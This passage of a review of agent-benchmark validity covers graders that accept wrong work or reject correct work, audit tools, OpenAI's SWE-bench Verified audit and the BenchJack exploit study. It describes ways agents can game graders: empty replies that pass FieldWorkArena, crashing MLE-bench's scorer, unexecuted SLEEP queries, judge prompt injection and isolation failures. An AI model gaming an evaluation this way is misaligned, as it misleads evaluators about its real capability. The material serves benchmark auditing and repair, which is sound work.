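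But the log records the text of a query even if part of it never runs. Suppose a query asks for users whose name is "jjrH" *and* for whom a `SLEEP` command returns a certain value. If no user has that name, the combined condition is false, so the database skips the `SLEEP` command. There is no delay and the attacker learns nothing, but the agent still passes because the word is in the log. Version 2.0 requires the agent to extract data from a specific column, which it can hardly do without a working attack.

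| Signal | How it could appear without the attack | Change in version 2.0 | Tasks affected | Largest fall in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A request reaches the forbidden server | The agent contacts it directly | Only the application can reach it | 3 | 10% |
| `SLEEP` is in the database log | The command is in a part of the query that never runs | The agent must extract specific data | 9 | 32.5% |
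| A login attempt | The grader counts a failed login as a success | The grader no longer does so | 2 | – |

The team also removed a shortcut from another task, where agents could open an administrator's page without logging in. Version 2.0 generates its secret values at run time, so a model cannot have memorised them in training.

ABC's headline figure for CVE-Bench, a 33-point reduction in overestimated performance, is the table's 32.5% rounded. It is the largest fall observed, not the fall in every agent's overall score. The `SLEEP` change affects only nine of CVE-Bench's 40 tasks, so it could lower an overall score by at most 22.5 points. The published figure presumably describes a smaller group of tasks.

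The two accounts also cite different checklist items for the same repairs. For the `SLEEP` flaw, the ABC paper cites O.g.1, on covering all successful states, while the version 2.0 announcement cites O.g.3, on ruling out trivial ones. O.g.3 fits better, because the grader accepted too much. For the forbidden server flaw, which an outlier exposed, the paper cites T.9, on automatic solvers, and the announcement cites T.10, on inspecting outliers in pilot runs.

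### Checks that skip the answer

Some graders never assess the work. FieldWorkArena is a benchmark of tasks from real field work, such as work on industrial sites. Its validation function gives full marks whenever the last message in the conversation came from the agent, whatever the message contains. According to the newsletter article *Every Major Agent Benchmark Just Got Hacked*, an empty reply passes all 890 tasks.

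Two Agent-Eval items address this kind of V6 flaw. L1 requires every category of task to go through the full scoring procedure, with no automatic marks. L2 requires authors to confirm that the grader calls its validation functions, since a reviewer may see a well-written function in the code and assume that it runs.

MLE-bench's grader mishandles errors. Each task has a scoring function taken from a Kaggle competition. If that function crashes, the surrounding code catches the error and returns no score, and later code doesn't treat the missing score as a failure. An agent can cause such a crash by submitting a file that passes the format check but contains values the scoring function can't process.

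The effect of this flaw depends on how an evaluator counts runs without a score. Suppose an agent wins medals in 15 of the 75 competitions, or 20%. If it crashes the grader in 25 of the others and the evaluator leaves those out of the total, its score rises to 15 out of 50, or 30%. If the evaluator counts them as competitions without a medal, the agent gains nothing. Wang and colleagues' MLE-bench exploit reconstructed the hidden answers and did not need this flaw.

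Zhu and colleagues nevertheless gave MLE-bench 100% for outcome validity. The only outcome item that applied was O.i.1, which requires a quality measure that agents cannot easily exploit, and they judged that leaderboard positions met this requirement. The item focuses on the choice of metric, but the flaw is in the code around the metric.

### What a null agent catches and misses

The null-agent test, item L3 of the Agent-Eval Checklist, takes little compute because it requires no model, and it would have exposed the problems in τ-bench and FieldWorkArena before release. On WebArena, a null agent passes about 4.4% of tasks. ABC's item R.13 covers reporting the results of trivial agents. Of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed, only GAIA satisfied it, by including results for a search engine.

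Testing with a null agent won't reveal flaws that an agent can trigger only by submitting something. The table shows which other test would expose each of these flaws.

| Flaw | Result with a null agent | A test that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench: forbidden requests need no action | Passes | The null agent is enough |
| FieldWorkArena: the grader ignores the answer | Passes | The null agent is enough |
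| WebArena: short references match long replies | Fails | An agent that lists many possible answers |
| SWE-bench: the tests miss some mistakes | Fails, because some required tests fail on the original code | Patches with known mistakes |
| KernelBench: the random inputs are too uniform | Fails, because there is no program to run | Programs that return a constant or work for only one layout |
| WebArena: the agent's text can steer the judge | Fails on tasks that need an answer | A wrong answer that contains instructions to the judge |
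| CVE-Bench: `SLEEP` in the log counts as an attack | Fails | A query in which the command never runs |
| MLE-bench: a crashed grader is not a failure | Does not trigger the crash | A well-formed file with invalid values |

A null agent's score of zero therefore gives little information about the false-pass rate *p*. In the example with 100 tasks, all seven false passes could come from plausible but wrong work. A null agent would then score zero, while the agent being tested would still score 37% instead of 30%.

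Random actions can reveal flaws that inaction does not. *CogArena* (2026) tests agents on interactive psychology experiments. Its developers did ten runs on each of ten tasks with a script that presses a random valid key on every trial. In an early round, random key presses too easily passed several of the grader's checks for behavioural patterns, so the developers tightened two checks, dropped one and replaced another.

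In the revised version, the script that presses random keys still averages 31.3 overall. It gets full marks for finishing the experiment every time, but only 0.159 and 0.184 out of 1 on the other two scoring levels. A null agent would never have finished, so testing one would not have shown how much credit the benchmark gives for finishing. The developers publish this baseline for each task, so readers can see that an agent with an overall score of 40 is less than 9 points above the script.

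## Tasks that fail correct work

False fails distort the scores of strong agents more than those of weak ones, while false passes do the opposite. Suppose a benchmark rejects 10% of correct work and never accepts wrong work. An agent that completes 20% of the tasks loses 2 points and scores 18%, while one that completes 90% loses 9 points and scores 81%. A perfect agent would score 90%. As models approach this ceiling, their scores level off, and readers may conclude that progress has stopped.

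### BenchGuard's subcategories and the nearest ABC items

The table illustrates each of BenchGuard's 14 subcategories with a fault that could occur in the `median` task. The match with ABC is approximate because ABC lists requirements and BenchGuard lists defects.

| Part | Subcategory | In the `median` task | Nearest ABC items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | Wrong logic or method | It does not sort the list | T.7 |
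| Reference solution | Wrong handling of data | It drops zeros before finding the median | T.7 |
| Reference solution | Wrong output format | It returns text where the instruction asks for a number | T.7 |
| Grader | Judge tied to one way of solving the task | A judging model rejects a program that finds the middle numbers without sorting | O.c.1 |
| Grader | Check that differs from the instruction | The tests check the mean | O.d.1 |
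| Grader | Valid output formats not handled | A text comparison accepts "3" but not "3.0" | O.a.1 |
| Grader | Wrong numerical tolerance | A test demands exactly 0.15 for `[0.1, 0.2]`, but Python's rounding gives 0.15000000000000002 | O.d.1 |
| Grader | Random variation ignored | A test draws new random numbers on each run but expects a fixed answer | O.f.2 |
| Instruction | Essential information missing | A test covers empty lists, which the instruction doesn't mention | T.8, O.h.1 |
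| Instruction | Contradiction | One sentence asks for the average of the two middle numbers, another for the lower one | T.8 |
| Instruction | Infeasible as written | The result must match a spreadsheet that the agent does not have | T.8 |
| Environment | Missing or conflicting packages | The container lacks a package that the tests import | T.1, T.9 |
| Environment | Wrong file paths | The tests look for `stats.py` in a folder that does not exist | T.9 |
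| Environment | Unavailable resources | The tests must download a file, but the container is offline | T.2, T.3 |

ABC includes checks of the reference answer (T.7) and the task's solvability (T.8) but doesn't list what can go wrong, so the subcategories are a useful supplement. The automatic solver in T.9 exposes missing packages and wrong paths because they make the reference solution crash. It usually can't expose an over-strict test, because the reference solution passes it.

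T.6 and T.10 also help authors avoid false fails, though neither matches a particular subcategory. T.6 requires a set-up that stays the same after release, which a reviewer can't confirm by comparing a task's files on a single day. T.10 is a way of finding defects. Zhu and colleagues suggest that easy tasks may be impossible if agents consistently fail them.

Some of these defects can also cause false passes. A tolerance can be too loose as well as too tight, and a wrong reference answer gives credit to any agent that makes the same mistake.

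### Instructions that disagree with the solution or the grader

ScienceAgentBench has 102 data-analysis tasks. Its creators and nine subject-matter experts reviewed them over several rounds, but Tu and colleagues still found 12 defects that the creators then confirmed. Seven were in instructions, four in reference solutions and one in a grader.

The most severe flaw was in task 29. Its instruction tells the agent to analyse `ecg_1000hz.csv`, a heart recording, but the reference solution reads `bio_eventrelated_100hz.csv`. The grader compares the agent's output with the reference solution's output, so an agent that follows the instruction is judged against results from different data. It can pass only by ignoring the named file and using the other one. Running the reference solution would not reveal the problem, because its behaviour does not depend on the instruction. Tu and colleagues propose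 changing the instruction to name the file that comes with the task.

Task 12 requires a ranked list of drugs with one SMILES per line. SMILES is a notation for writing a molecule's structure as a string of characters. For example, the antiviral drug foscarnet can be written `O=C(O)P(=O)(O)O`. The grader searches the agent's lines for the word "Foscarnet". A correct list of SMILES strings doesn't contain that word, so it fails, while an agent that ignores the format and writes drug names can pass. Changing either the grader or the instruction would fix this. A grader for SMILES would need more than a plain text comparison, which would accept only one string even though a molecule can have several valid ones.

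BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, contains a less certain case. One question is about "all significantly differentially expressed genes", meaning genes whose activity differs reliably between groups of samples. The reference program first removes two samples, KL3 and WL3. There may have been a good scientific reason for this, but the instruction doesn't mention the removal, so an agent that keeps all the data may find a different set of significant genes. Nobody has confirmed this as a defect, but Tu and colleagues call it a strong possible inconsistency and suggest either documenting the removal or keeping the samples.

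Missing information was the most common problem that independent experts corrected in BIXBench. They revised 17 of 50 questions, and Tu and colleagues divided the revisions into 24 issues. In 21 of these, the instruction left out information. For example, one question asked about "benign" gene variants without specifying whether "likely benign" ones counted. The other three issues were logic errors in the reference solution or answer.

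### Environments that lack something or change

An environment can make a clear instruction impossible to follow. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues give the example of a task that tells the agent to inspect a project's history with `git log`, in a container where Git is not installed. In the original SWE-bench, some tests could fail only because of the operating system or Python version.

ABC's three items on tools (T.1 to T.3) address such problems. Zhu and colleagues want an evaluation to stop when an outside service fails, so that users know about the outage. Otherwise it could appear in the results as a failure by the agent.

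A task can also break after release. OSWorld's browser tasks use live websites, and many of its graders find the relevant part of a page by its labels or position in the page's code. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to the sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome section. They estimate that this lowered the section score of UI-TARS, then the best open-source agent on OSWorld, by 28 percentage points. That estimate is better read as an upper limit, because 13 tasks are 28% of 46 and UI-TARS would have had to pass all 13 to lose that much.

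None of the 12 confirmed defects in ScienceAgentBench was in the environment, but that may not be typical. In a preliminary audit of ProgramBench, where agents rebuild programs from scratch, 88 of 114 likely findings concerned the environment or its configuration. The maintainers have confirmed only some of the 114.

### Why OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 partly to remove tasks that rejected correct work. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. One of their criteria was whether the tests might reject valid solutions, according to *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026). OpenAI kept 500 tasks.

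OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: many tests reject correct solutions, and models have seen the tasks and their fixes in training. The best scores had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models.

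It audited the 138 tasks (27.6% of the benchmark) that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and a further team rechecked the problems they reported. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks, or 82:

- In 49 tasks (35.5%), the tests required particular implementation details. OpenAI called these tests narrow.
- In 26 tasks (18.8%), the tests checked for features that the instruction didn't mention. OpenAI called these tests wide.
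- The other seven tasks (5.1%) had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% figure measures false fails, since the post says that the flawed tests "reject functionally correct submissions". *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* interprets the figure the same way. It is wrong to cite it as the share of tests that accept wrong patches. That is a separate problem, and the audit was unlikely to find many such tests because it examined tasks that a model kept failing.

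The figure also does not apply to all 500 tasks, because OpenAI deliberately audited the ones most likely to be faulty. The 82 tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark. If no agent could pass any of them honestly, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, less than 3 points above the best score at the time. That ceiling is approximate, because OpenAI describes the 82 tasks as extremely difficult or impossible, so an agent might pass some of them, and because it did not audit 362 of the 500 tasks.

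One task with a narrow test comes from pylint, a program that checks Python code. According to the bug report, type hints should appear in diagrams. The official fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which the test file imports by name. The bug report doesn't mention this function, so a patch that produces the right diagrams but uses a different function name fails with an import error before any tests run.

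A task from sympy, a mathematics library, has wide tests, meaning they check for behavior the instruction doesn't describe. The official code change fixed three separate bugs in one function, but the instruction describes only one. Models often fixed that bug correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and OpenAI took this as a sign of memorisation. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the instruction did not clearly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that the web framework Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

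OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but later retracted the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken, including some whose tests are too weak. The post also renames the two main categories, calling narrow tests "overly strict tests" and wide tests "underspecified prompts". The second new name attributes the flaw to the instruction instead of the tests. Either description is reasonable, since an author could fix such a task by deleting the extra tests or by describing the extra features.

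### ELT-Bench-Verified: scores before and after correction

In ELT-Bench, agents build data pipelines by copying data from several sources into a warehouse and transforming it into tables that match a written specification. The benchmark's three creators also worked on ABC. In *ELT-Bench-Verified*, Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues (2026) reran one of the original agents with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agent loaded the data correctly in 96% of tasks but produced only 46 of the 203 required tables (22.66%).

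A table passes only if all its columns match the reference. In the 81 tasks where the agent produced tables that failed, 660 columns did not match. For each one, a language model tried to write a query that reproduced the reference values, which showed where the agent's version differed. A data engineer then checked each resulting report and attributed 442 mismatches to the agent and 218 (33.0%) to the benchmark.

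| Fault in the benchmark | Columns | Example | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader rejects an equivalent answer | 156 | The agent gives a growth rate as 0.0441, and the reference has 4.41 (per cent) | More tolerant comparison |
| The specification is ambiguous | 32 | "The 2010 season" in football, where seasons span two calendar years | None |
| The reference values are wrong | 30 | The "most influential user" turns out to be two users ranked about 306th by reputation | Column removed |

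The paper calls the 156 cases "evaluation false positives", because the grader reported errors that weren't there. They are false fails.

With these corrections, the same agent and model passed 66 tables, or 32.51%. The more tolerant grader alone added 15 tables, removing columns alone added four, and one more table needed both changes. A second agent rose from 41 tables to 66, which eliminated the first agent's five-table lead, although the two agents did not pass the same tables.

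In the paper, 67 of the 81 failed tasks (82.7%) contained at least one fault in the benchmark. The agent had also made mistakes in most of those tasks, and 12 failed only because of the benchmark.

Zanoli and colleagues also tested the new grader on a sample of columns. Three engineers, who did not know either grader's verdict, agreed with all 20 sampled changes from mismatch to match. But the audit covered only mismatches, so it could only raise the score. Any wrong columns that the original grader had accepted still count as correct.

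### Missing information or a hard task

Zanoli and colleagues left the 32 ambiguous columns alone because they think agents should be able to handle unclear requirements. That aim is fair, but this benchmark tests it poorly. A human analyst could ask the client which season they meant, but the agent has to guess, and the grader accepts only one reading. An agent that chose the 2009/10 season matched the reference for about 40% of the teams. Choosing 2010/11 would have matched it for all of them without showing any more skill.

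Wang, Bianchi and colleagues use a thought experiment to separate ambiguity from difficulty. The auditor imagines giving only the instruction to five experienced developers and asks whether most of them could reliably produce something the tests accept. Under this rule, a clear but very hard task is not flawed. A vague task is also acceptable if it has one standard approach, because experienced developers would know to use it.

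Under BenchGuard's auditing prompt, a task's instruction can omit file and column names if the agent can look them up, but it usually has to state thresholds and statistical methods, which the agent can't discover. In one BIXBench task, the instruction is to compare disease and control samples, but the reference program also adjusts for sex. Competent statisticians could disagree about whether to make that adjustment, and the files don't show whether the expected answer includes it.

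### Why expert authors miss these flaws

Tu and colleagues use the term solution fixation for authors' tendency to regard their own choices as too obvious to mention. They take the idea from a 1991 study of how designers become attached to an existing design, and combine it with the "curse of knowledge", the difficulty of imagining not knowing something. They argue that the same habit also produces graders that do not match the task. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues similarly argue that domain experts are the least likely to state their assumptions.

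Neither team tested this interpretation. It fits the two removed samples in BIXBench well, because all five language models that audited the task reported the removal and the expert reviewers did not. It fits the wrong file name in task 29 less well. That error looks like a simple slip, since nobody would think a different file was too obvious to mention. The experts who screened SWE-bench Verified had not written the fixes, so attachment to their own solutions cannot explain what they missed, though reading the official fix first might have had a similar effect.

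OpenAI explains that tests in SWE-bench and its successors can fail correct solutions because developers wrote each test to check one particular code change, long before anyone used it to grade other people's solutions. A test that imports `get_annotation` was adequate to check the original change.

A sensible precaution against failing correct work is to have people do the task from the instruction alone. Zanoli and colleagues did this, hoping to replace the wrong reference values for the 30 columns. Three data engineers wrote their own queries without seeing any earlier answer, and pairs of engineers agreed on only 57.8% of the columns on average. The researchers concluded that no correct answer could be established and removed all 30 columns.

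### Proving and repairing a false fail

Running a test on a suitable program gives firmer evidence that the test is too strict than a reviewer's opinion does. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) applies this method to SWE-Gym, a set of 2,438 programming tasks. When a language model suspects that a check is too strict, a coding agent writes a "witness", a patch that follows the instruction but differs from the official fix in the suspicious detail. For `median`, a witness would average the middle numbers correctly but raise a different error message from the official fix for an empty list. If the tests reject the witness, the audit has found a false fail, though someone still has to judge whether the witness satisfies the instruction.

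The audit usually repairs a task by adding the missing requirement to the instruction and leaving the tests unchanged. This is hard because the new text must not give away the solution. Only 184 of 588 attempted repairs passed both a check for leaks and a repeat of the audit. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) treats very long requirement sections as a warning sign because they often transcribed the official patch. That revision cut the benchmark from 731 tasks to 642, repairing some faulty tasks and discarding others.

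Repairing a benchmark can lower scores as well as raise them. The ScienceAgentBench team released a corrected version after checking the problems BenchGuard had reported. Of the five results Tu and colleagues list for that version, four rose by 0.3 to 2.0 points and one fell by 1.9, which suggests that the old version had also accepted some wrong work.

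## What audits find when the checklists are applied

An auditor can look for benchmark flaws by scoring a checklist by hand, having a language model read the task files, having a model read recordings of agents at work, or building an exploit and running it. These methods differ widely in cost and in how much their results prove.

| Method | Steps | What counts as proof | Stated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
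| Scoring by hand (ABC) | Mark each checklist item as met or not, then run an experiment on each suspected flaw | A measured error in the score | None |
| A model reads the task files (BenchGuard; Auto Benchmark Audit in static mode) | Compare the instruction, solution, grader and environment, then list findings with evidence | A person's confirmation of the finding | BenchGuard: $0.12 per task with Claude Opus 4.6, $0.29 with five models. Auto Benchmark Audit: about $0.60 per task |
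| A model reads recorded runs (the same tools with extra input) | As above, plus an agent's program or actions and its test results | A person's confirmation, which a recording of rejected correct work makes easier | BenchGuard: $27.57 for 102 tasks with five models, against $22.72 without the runs |
| Building an exploit (BenchJack) | Map the harness, scan it for flaws, write an exploit and run the benchmark | A high score for an agent that did no work | None, though it "can be costly for bigger benchmarks" |

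### Scoring by hand

Zhu and colleagues applied ABC to ten popular open-source benchmarks, chosen to cover every type of capability and grading method on their list. The ten were SWE-bench, SWE-Lancer, KernelBench, BIRD (database queries), Cybench, MLE-bench, GAIA, τ-bench, WebArena and OSWorld. The researchers scored every applicable item, then designed experiments to confirm the issues they found.

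Seven of the ten benchmarks had flaws in outcome validity, seven had flaws in task validity, and all ten had limitations in reporting. Eight did not acknowledge weaknesses in their design or implementation. The reporting result sounds worse than it is because missing any one of the 13 reporting items counts as a limitation.

The experiments are stronger evidence than the checklist scores. In two of the six main measurements, a null agent scores 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks, and an agent can score 100% on SWE-Lancer without doing any work. Five of the six flaws inflate scores, and only the broken websites in OSWorld lower them. This may be partly because false passes are easier to demonstrate. An auditor can expose one by running a trivial agent, but exposing a false fail requires a correct solution that the grader rejects.

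The accuracy of hand scoring also depends on how well the reviewer reads the code. MLE-bench, for example, received full marks for outcome validity even though its grader mishandles crashes. The ten benchmarks are not a random sample, so seven in ten is a poor estimate of how common such flaws are in general.

### A model reading the task files

BenchGuard gives a language model the four parts of a task in a single prompt, and the model works through six phases:

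1. It works out what output the instruction asks for.
2. It traces the reference solution and checks the method, data and output format.
3. It checks whether the grading script measures what the instruction requests.
4. It looks for requirements that are missing, contradictory or impossible.
5. It looks for wrong paths, missing packages and unavailable resources.
6. It merges duplicate findings and writes the report.

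Each finding cites lines of code and carries a confidence score from 0 to 1, which is the model's own guess. BenchGuard drops findings that score below 0.3. Tu and colleagues warn that neither the confidence scores nor the severity labels are calibrated, so findings with a confidence of 0.9 may be right much less than 90% of the time.

Auto Benchmark Audit uses two agents. A collector downloads the benchmark and records where each task's instruction, tests and solution are. An auditor, normally Claude Opus 4.7, then opens those files with ordinary command-line tools and compares them with the rubric. For every finding, the auditor must give a category, a severity, the supporting files, the likely harm and a suggested fix. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues could use the same auditing prompt on all 168 benchmarks because the collector adapts to each benchmark's format. COBA also audits benchmarks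 by reading their contents.

BenchGuard's audit of ScienceAgentBench discovered 12 defects that the benchmark's creators confirmed. Claude Opus 4.6 identified 10 of them from the task files, the other four models identified 7 each, and the five together identified 11. These counts show how much the models differ, but they are not a fair test of recall because the defects came from BenchGuard's own audit.

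BixBench is a better test of BenchGuard because the experts who revised its questions worked independently of BenchGuard. Tu and colleagues used a language model to compare BenchGuard's findings with the 24 issues in those revisions, then checked by hand every exact match behind the headline result. The five models together matched 20 of the 24 issues (83.3%), and the best single model, Opus 4.6, matched 13 (54.2%). Only one issue, an ambiguous "frequency ratio", was completely missed by all five models.

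But nearly all the issues in the test were gaps in the instructions, so it provides little evidence about how well BenchGuard finds faulty graders or environments, and none about how well it finds ways to cheat.

Using five models also creates more work for the reviewer, because together the models produced 383 findings on the 50 tasks, including duplicates. At least one model matched 20 of the experts' issues, but only 15 were matched by two or more models and 11 by three or more. A benchmark team that acted only on majority votes would have missed more than half of the experts' issues.

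The researchers also sorted the 272 findings that did not match an expert revision. Most were warnings about the grader, debatable scientific choices or requests for minor clarification. Twenty-four looked like real inconsistencies, covering five separate problems. The sorting was a quick triage that took under an hour, or about 13 seconds per finding.

In static mode, Auto Benchmark Audit examined 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It reported at least one major issue in 8,819 tasks (25.7%) and only minor issues in another 15.1%. At $0.60 per task, an audit of this size would cost about $21,000.

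| Field | Tasks audited | With a major issue | With only minor issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents and tool use | 3,337 | 20.6% | 20.3% |
| Coding | 5,041 | 14.1% | 14.2% |
| Professional work | 1,160 | 38.4% | 24.4% |
| Medicine | 4,014 | 41.5% | 13.3% |
| Safety and alignment | 3,900 | 42.2% | 15.7% |
| Mathematics | 3,060 | 13.2% | 8.1% |
| All nine fields | 34,285 | 25.7% | 15.1% |

The 20.6% figure is more relevant to agent benchmarks than the overall rate, but individual benchmarks vary widely. The auditor reported major issues in 44 of the 108 tasks in Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks that use many tools, and in none of the 114 telecom tasks in τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench.

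In one confirmed example from the 89-task Terminal-Bench 2, the agent must install Windows 3.11 in an emulator and let outside programs control the keyboard. The emulator supports several ways to control the keyboard, but the test works only with a control socket at `/tmp/qemu-monitor.sock`, a path not given in the instruction.

### A model reading recorded runs

In its trajectory mode, Auto Benchmark Audit reads the task files along with a recording of an agent's attempt at the task, including the agent's actions and the test output. The recording can reveal a service that failed silently or a website that has changed since the benchmark was released.

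Wang, Bianchi and colleagues ran both modes on eight benchmarks. On average, the share of tasks flagged with major issues was 8.5 percentage points higher in trajectory mode than in static mode. Excluding one very small benchmark, static mode reported a major issue in only 53% of the tasks where trajectory mode did. Static mode, which reads only the files, therefore missed or downgraded almost half of these findings, although the researchers see the result as support for it. Static mode also has its own strengths, such as spotting ambiguous metadata.

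The researchers compared the flags with the agents' results to check whether the auditor was flagging tasks just because the agent had failed them. On most of the benchmarks, trajectory mode also flagged a fair number of tasks that the agent had passed, so failure alone does not explain the extra findings.

BenchGuard's results suggest that records of agents' runs need to be detailed. On ScienceAgentBench, Tu and colleagues gave the five auditing models the agents' complete programs. Together, the models then found all 12 defects, up from 11, and GPT-5.4 alone improved from seven to ten. On BixBench, the models were given only short summaries of the runs. Gemini 3.0 Flash improved from 11 issues to 16, but Opus 4.6 did worse, and the combined total rose by only one.

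### Recall and false alarms

Recall is the share of known flaws that an audit found, and precision is the share of its findings that are correct. Measuring either requires a trustworthy list of flaws. The best available list for agent benchmarks comes from the Terminal-Bench 2 maintainers, who proposed fixes to 22 tasks without seeing the audit. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues used these fixes to compile a list of 21 issues in 18 tasks.

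In the table, a strict match means the finding and the known issue have the same cause. The looser count also includes partial matches, where the auditor noticed the right area but described a different problem. All single-model results are for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Known issues | Auditor | Recall, strict | Recall with partial matches | Precision, strict | Precision with partial matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
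| Terminal-Bench 2: 21 from maintainers' fixes | Auto Benchmark Audit, recorded runs | 14 (66.7%) | 17 (81.0%) | 58.3% | 70.8% |
| BixBench: 24 from expert revisions | Auto Benchmark Audit | 15 (62.5%) | 19 (79.2%) | 50.0% | 71.4% |
| BixBench: the same 24 | BenchGuard, one model | 13 (54.2%) | 19 (79.2%) | 38.7% | 67.7% |
| BixBench: the same 24 | BenchGuard, five models | 20 (83.3%) | 23 (95.8%) | – | – |
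| ScienceAgentBench: 12 confirmed defects | Auto Benchmark Audit | 10 (83.3%) | 11 (91.7%) | 40.7% | 51.9% |
| ScienceAgentBench: the same 12 | BenchGuard, one model | 10 (83.3%) | 11 (91.7%) | – | 58.1% |

The gap between the two tools on BixBench is only two issues, too few to show that one is better.

The Terminal-Bench recall depends on what counts as a flaw. The researchers left out the fixes to four tasks as routine maintenance, but two of those fixes prevented programs from running out of memory. Such resource problems can make correct work fail, and BenchGuard's taxonomy has a subcategory for them. If these two counted as missed flaws, strict recall would be 14 of 23, or 61%. One of the four issues that the audit missed completely was a set of leftover files that allowed agents to cheat.

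The precision figures are probably too low, because the lists of known flaws are incomplete. A finding that matches no known flaw may be a false alarm or a flaw that the experts missed, such as the silent removal of two samples by BixBench's reference program. On Terminal-Bench 2, the auditor flagged 11 tasks that the maintainers had not changed. The researchers checked seven of those tasks by hand. The auditor had made 11 findings on them, and the researchers judged eight correct and one partly correct.

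They also reviewed samples from 12 widely used benchmarks. In static mode, 73% of 56 major findings were correct, and 91% were at least partly correct. For 30 minor findings, the figures were 63% and 83%, so the severity rating is only a weak sign of whether a finding is real. Trajectory mode did better on SWE-bench Verified, where 23 of 25 major findings (92%) were correct.

One false alarm concerned a Toolathlon task that asks for official sources about AI models. The auditor objected that the task broke this rule because the only accepted link for one model led to a private individual's copy of the code. The argument is plausible, but the human reviewer disagreed with it.

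These checks only partly support the 25.7% figure. If each flagged task had one finding and 73% of findings were correct, about 19% of tasks would have a major flaw. But none of the 12 sampled benchmarks came from medicine or safety, the two fields with the highest reported rates. The Terminal-Bench recall doesn't apply to the 25.7% figure either, because it comes from the other audit mode and an older model. On SWE-bench Verified, the static audit reported major issues in 21 of the 500 tasks, far fewer than the 82 that OpenAI's engineers found among 138 tasks.

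### Scores after removing the flagged tasks

Removing every task that trajectory mode flagged raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. The table shows some of the agents that Wang, Bianchi and colleagues re-ranked, with each agent's rank in brackets.

| Benchmark | Agent | Published score | Without major issues | Without major or minor issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
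| SWE-bench Verified | Sonar Foundation Agent, Claude 4.5 Opus | 79.2% (1) | 84.1% (1) | 90.8% (1) |
| SWE-bench Verified | EPAM AI/Run, Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% (5) | 81.3% (7) | 87.5% (13) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Warp | 75.6% (11) | 79.7% (15) | 88.3% (4) |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Codex, GPT-5.5 | 82.2% (1) | 87.7% (1) | 90.8% (1) |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | ForgeCode, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.4% (5) | 83.3% (7) | 85.9% (12) |
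| Terminal-Bench 2 | Terminus-KIRA, Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.7% (11) | 83.2% (9) | 88.4% (4) |

Higher scores are expected if many of the removed tasks rejected correct work, but scores would also rise if the auditor had mistaken hard tasks for faulty ones. The high precision on SWE-bench Verified makes that mistake less likely for its major findings, but nobody checked a similar sample of the minor findings from trajectory mode. These account for more than half of the leading agent's gain on that benchmark.

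The changes in rank need even more caution. Warp falls four places if only the tasks with major issues are removed, but rises seven if those with minor issues are removed too. On the most heavily filtered version of SWE-bench Verified, 0.8 points separate fourth place from fifteenth, a difference of at most four tasks. Each benchmark's leader stays the same under either filter.

### Building a working exploit

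BenchJack uses a coding agent (Claude Code in the published experiments) to attack a benchmark in three stages. During reconnaissance, the agent finds the scoring code, lists the tasks and maps where the tested agent's output reaches the grader. It then scans for each of the eight classes, V1 to V8, with help from programs that search for dangerous commands such as `eval`. Finally, it writes an exploit, runs it, studies the tasks that still fail and tries again.

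The exploit has to work under the conditions of a normal evaluation. It must start the benchmark through its official entry point and use an ordinary agent scaffold. It can't alter the benchmark beforehand, and it can use only information and actions available to a model during the run. Without these rules, typing a perfect score into the evaluation computer would count as an exploit.

Wang and colleagues ran BenchJack on ten benchmarks and obtained near-perfect scores on nine without solving any tasks. The exception was AgentBench, where the exploit worked only on the database tasks.

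Two of the exploits are questionable. BenchJack's instructions forbid the tested agent from downloading files to cheat, but the MLE-bench exploit downloads the original competition data. The WebArena exploit also supplies the judging model's answers itself, which a real agent could not normally do, though this does not affect the 335 tasks scored by string matching alone. The high scores on the other benchmarks do not depend on either shortcut.

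BenchJack also reported 219 distinct flaws. This number is much weaker evidence than the exploits, because most of the flaws come from the scanning stage, where a model reads code and records suspected flaws. A successful exploit confirms only the flaws it uses, and the researchers give no precision figure for the rest.

Most of the 219 flaws belong to categories V2, V3, V6 and V7. V3 had the most severe findings. The major flaws, those that made the exploits possible, are distributed differently across the categories, and some benchmarks have two of them.

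| Class | Benchmarks where it was a major flaw |
|---|---|
| V1. Isolation failure | FrontierSWE, SkillsBench, SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench |
| V7. Trusting untrusted output | FrontierSWE, OSWorld, SWE-bench Pro, SWE-bench Verified |
| V2. Answers shipped with the test | MLE-bench, WebArena |
| V3. Remote code execution into the evaluator | AgentBench, NetArena |
| V5. Weak string matching | WebArena |
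| V6. Evaluation logic gaps | MLE-bench |
| V4. LLM-judge prompt injection; V8. Excessive permissions | None |

V1 accounts for relatively few of the 219 flaws but was a major flaw in four of the ten benchmarks. A benchmark team that prioritized repairs by the number of flaws in each class would probably fix the wrong ones first.

The exploits give a very different picture from Auto Benchmark Audit, which examined several of the same benchmarks.

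| Benchmark | Tasks with a major issue in the static audit | Tasks passed by the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE | 4 of 17 (24%) | 17 of 17 (100%) |
| OSWorld | 60 of 369 (16%) | 369 of 369 (100%) |
| SWE-bench Pro | 85 of 731 (12%) | 731 of 731 (100%) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 21 of 500 (4%) | 500 of 500 (100%) |

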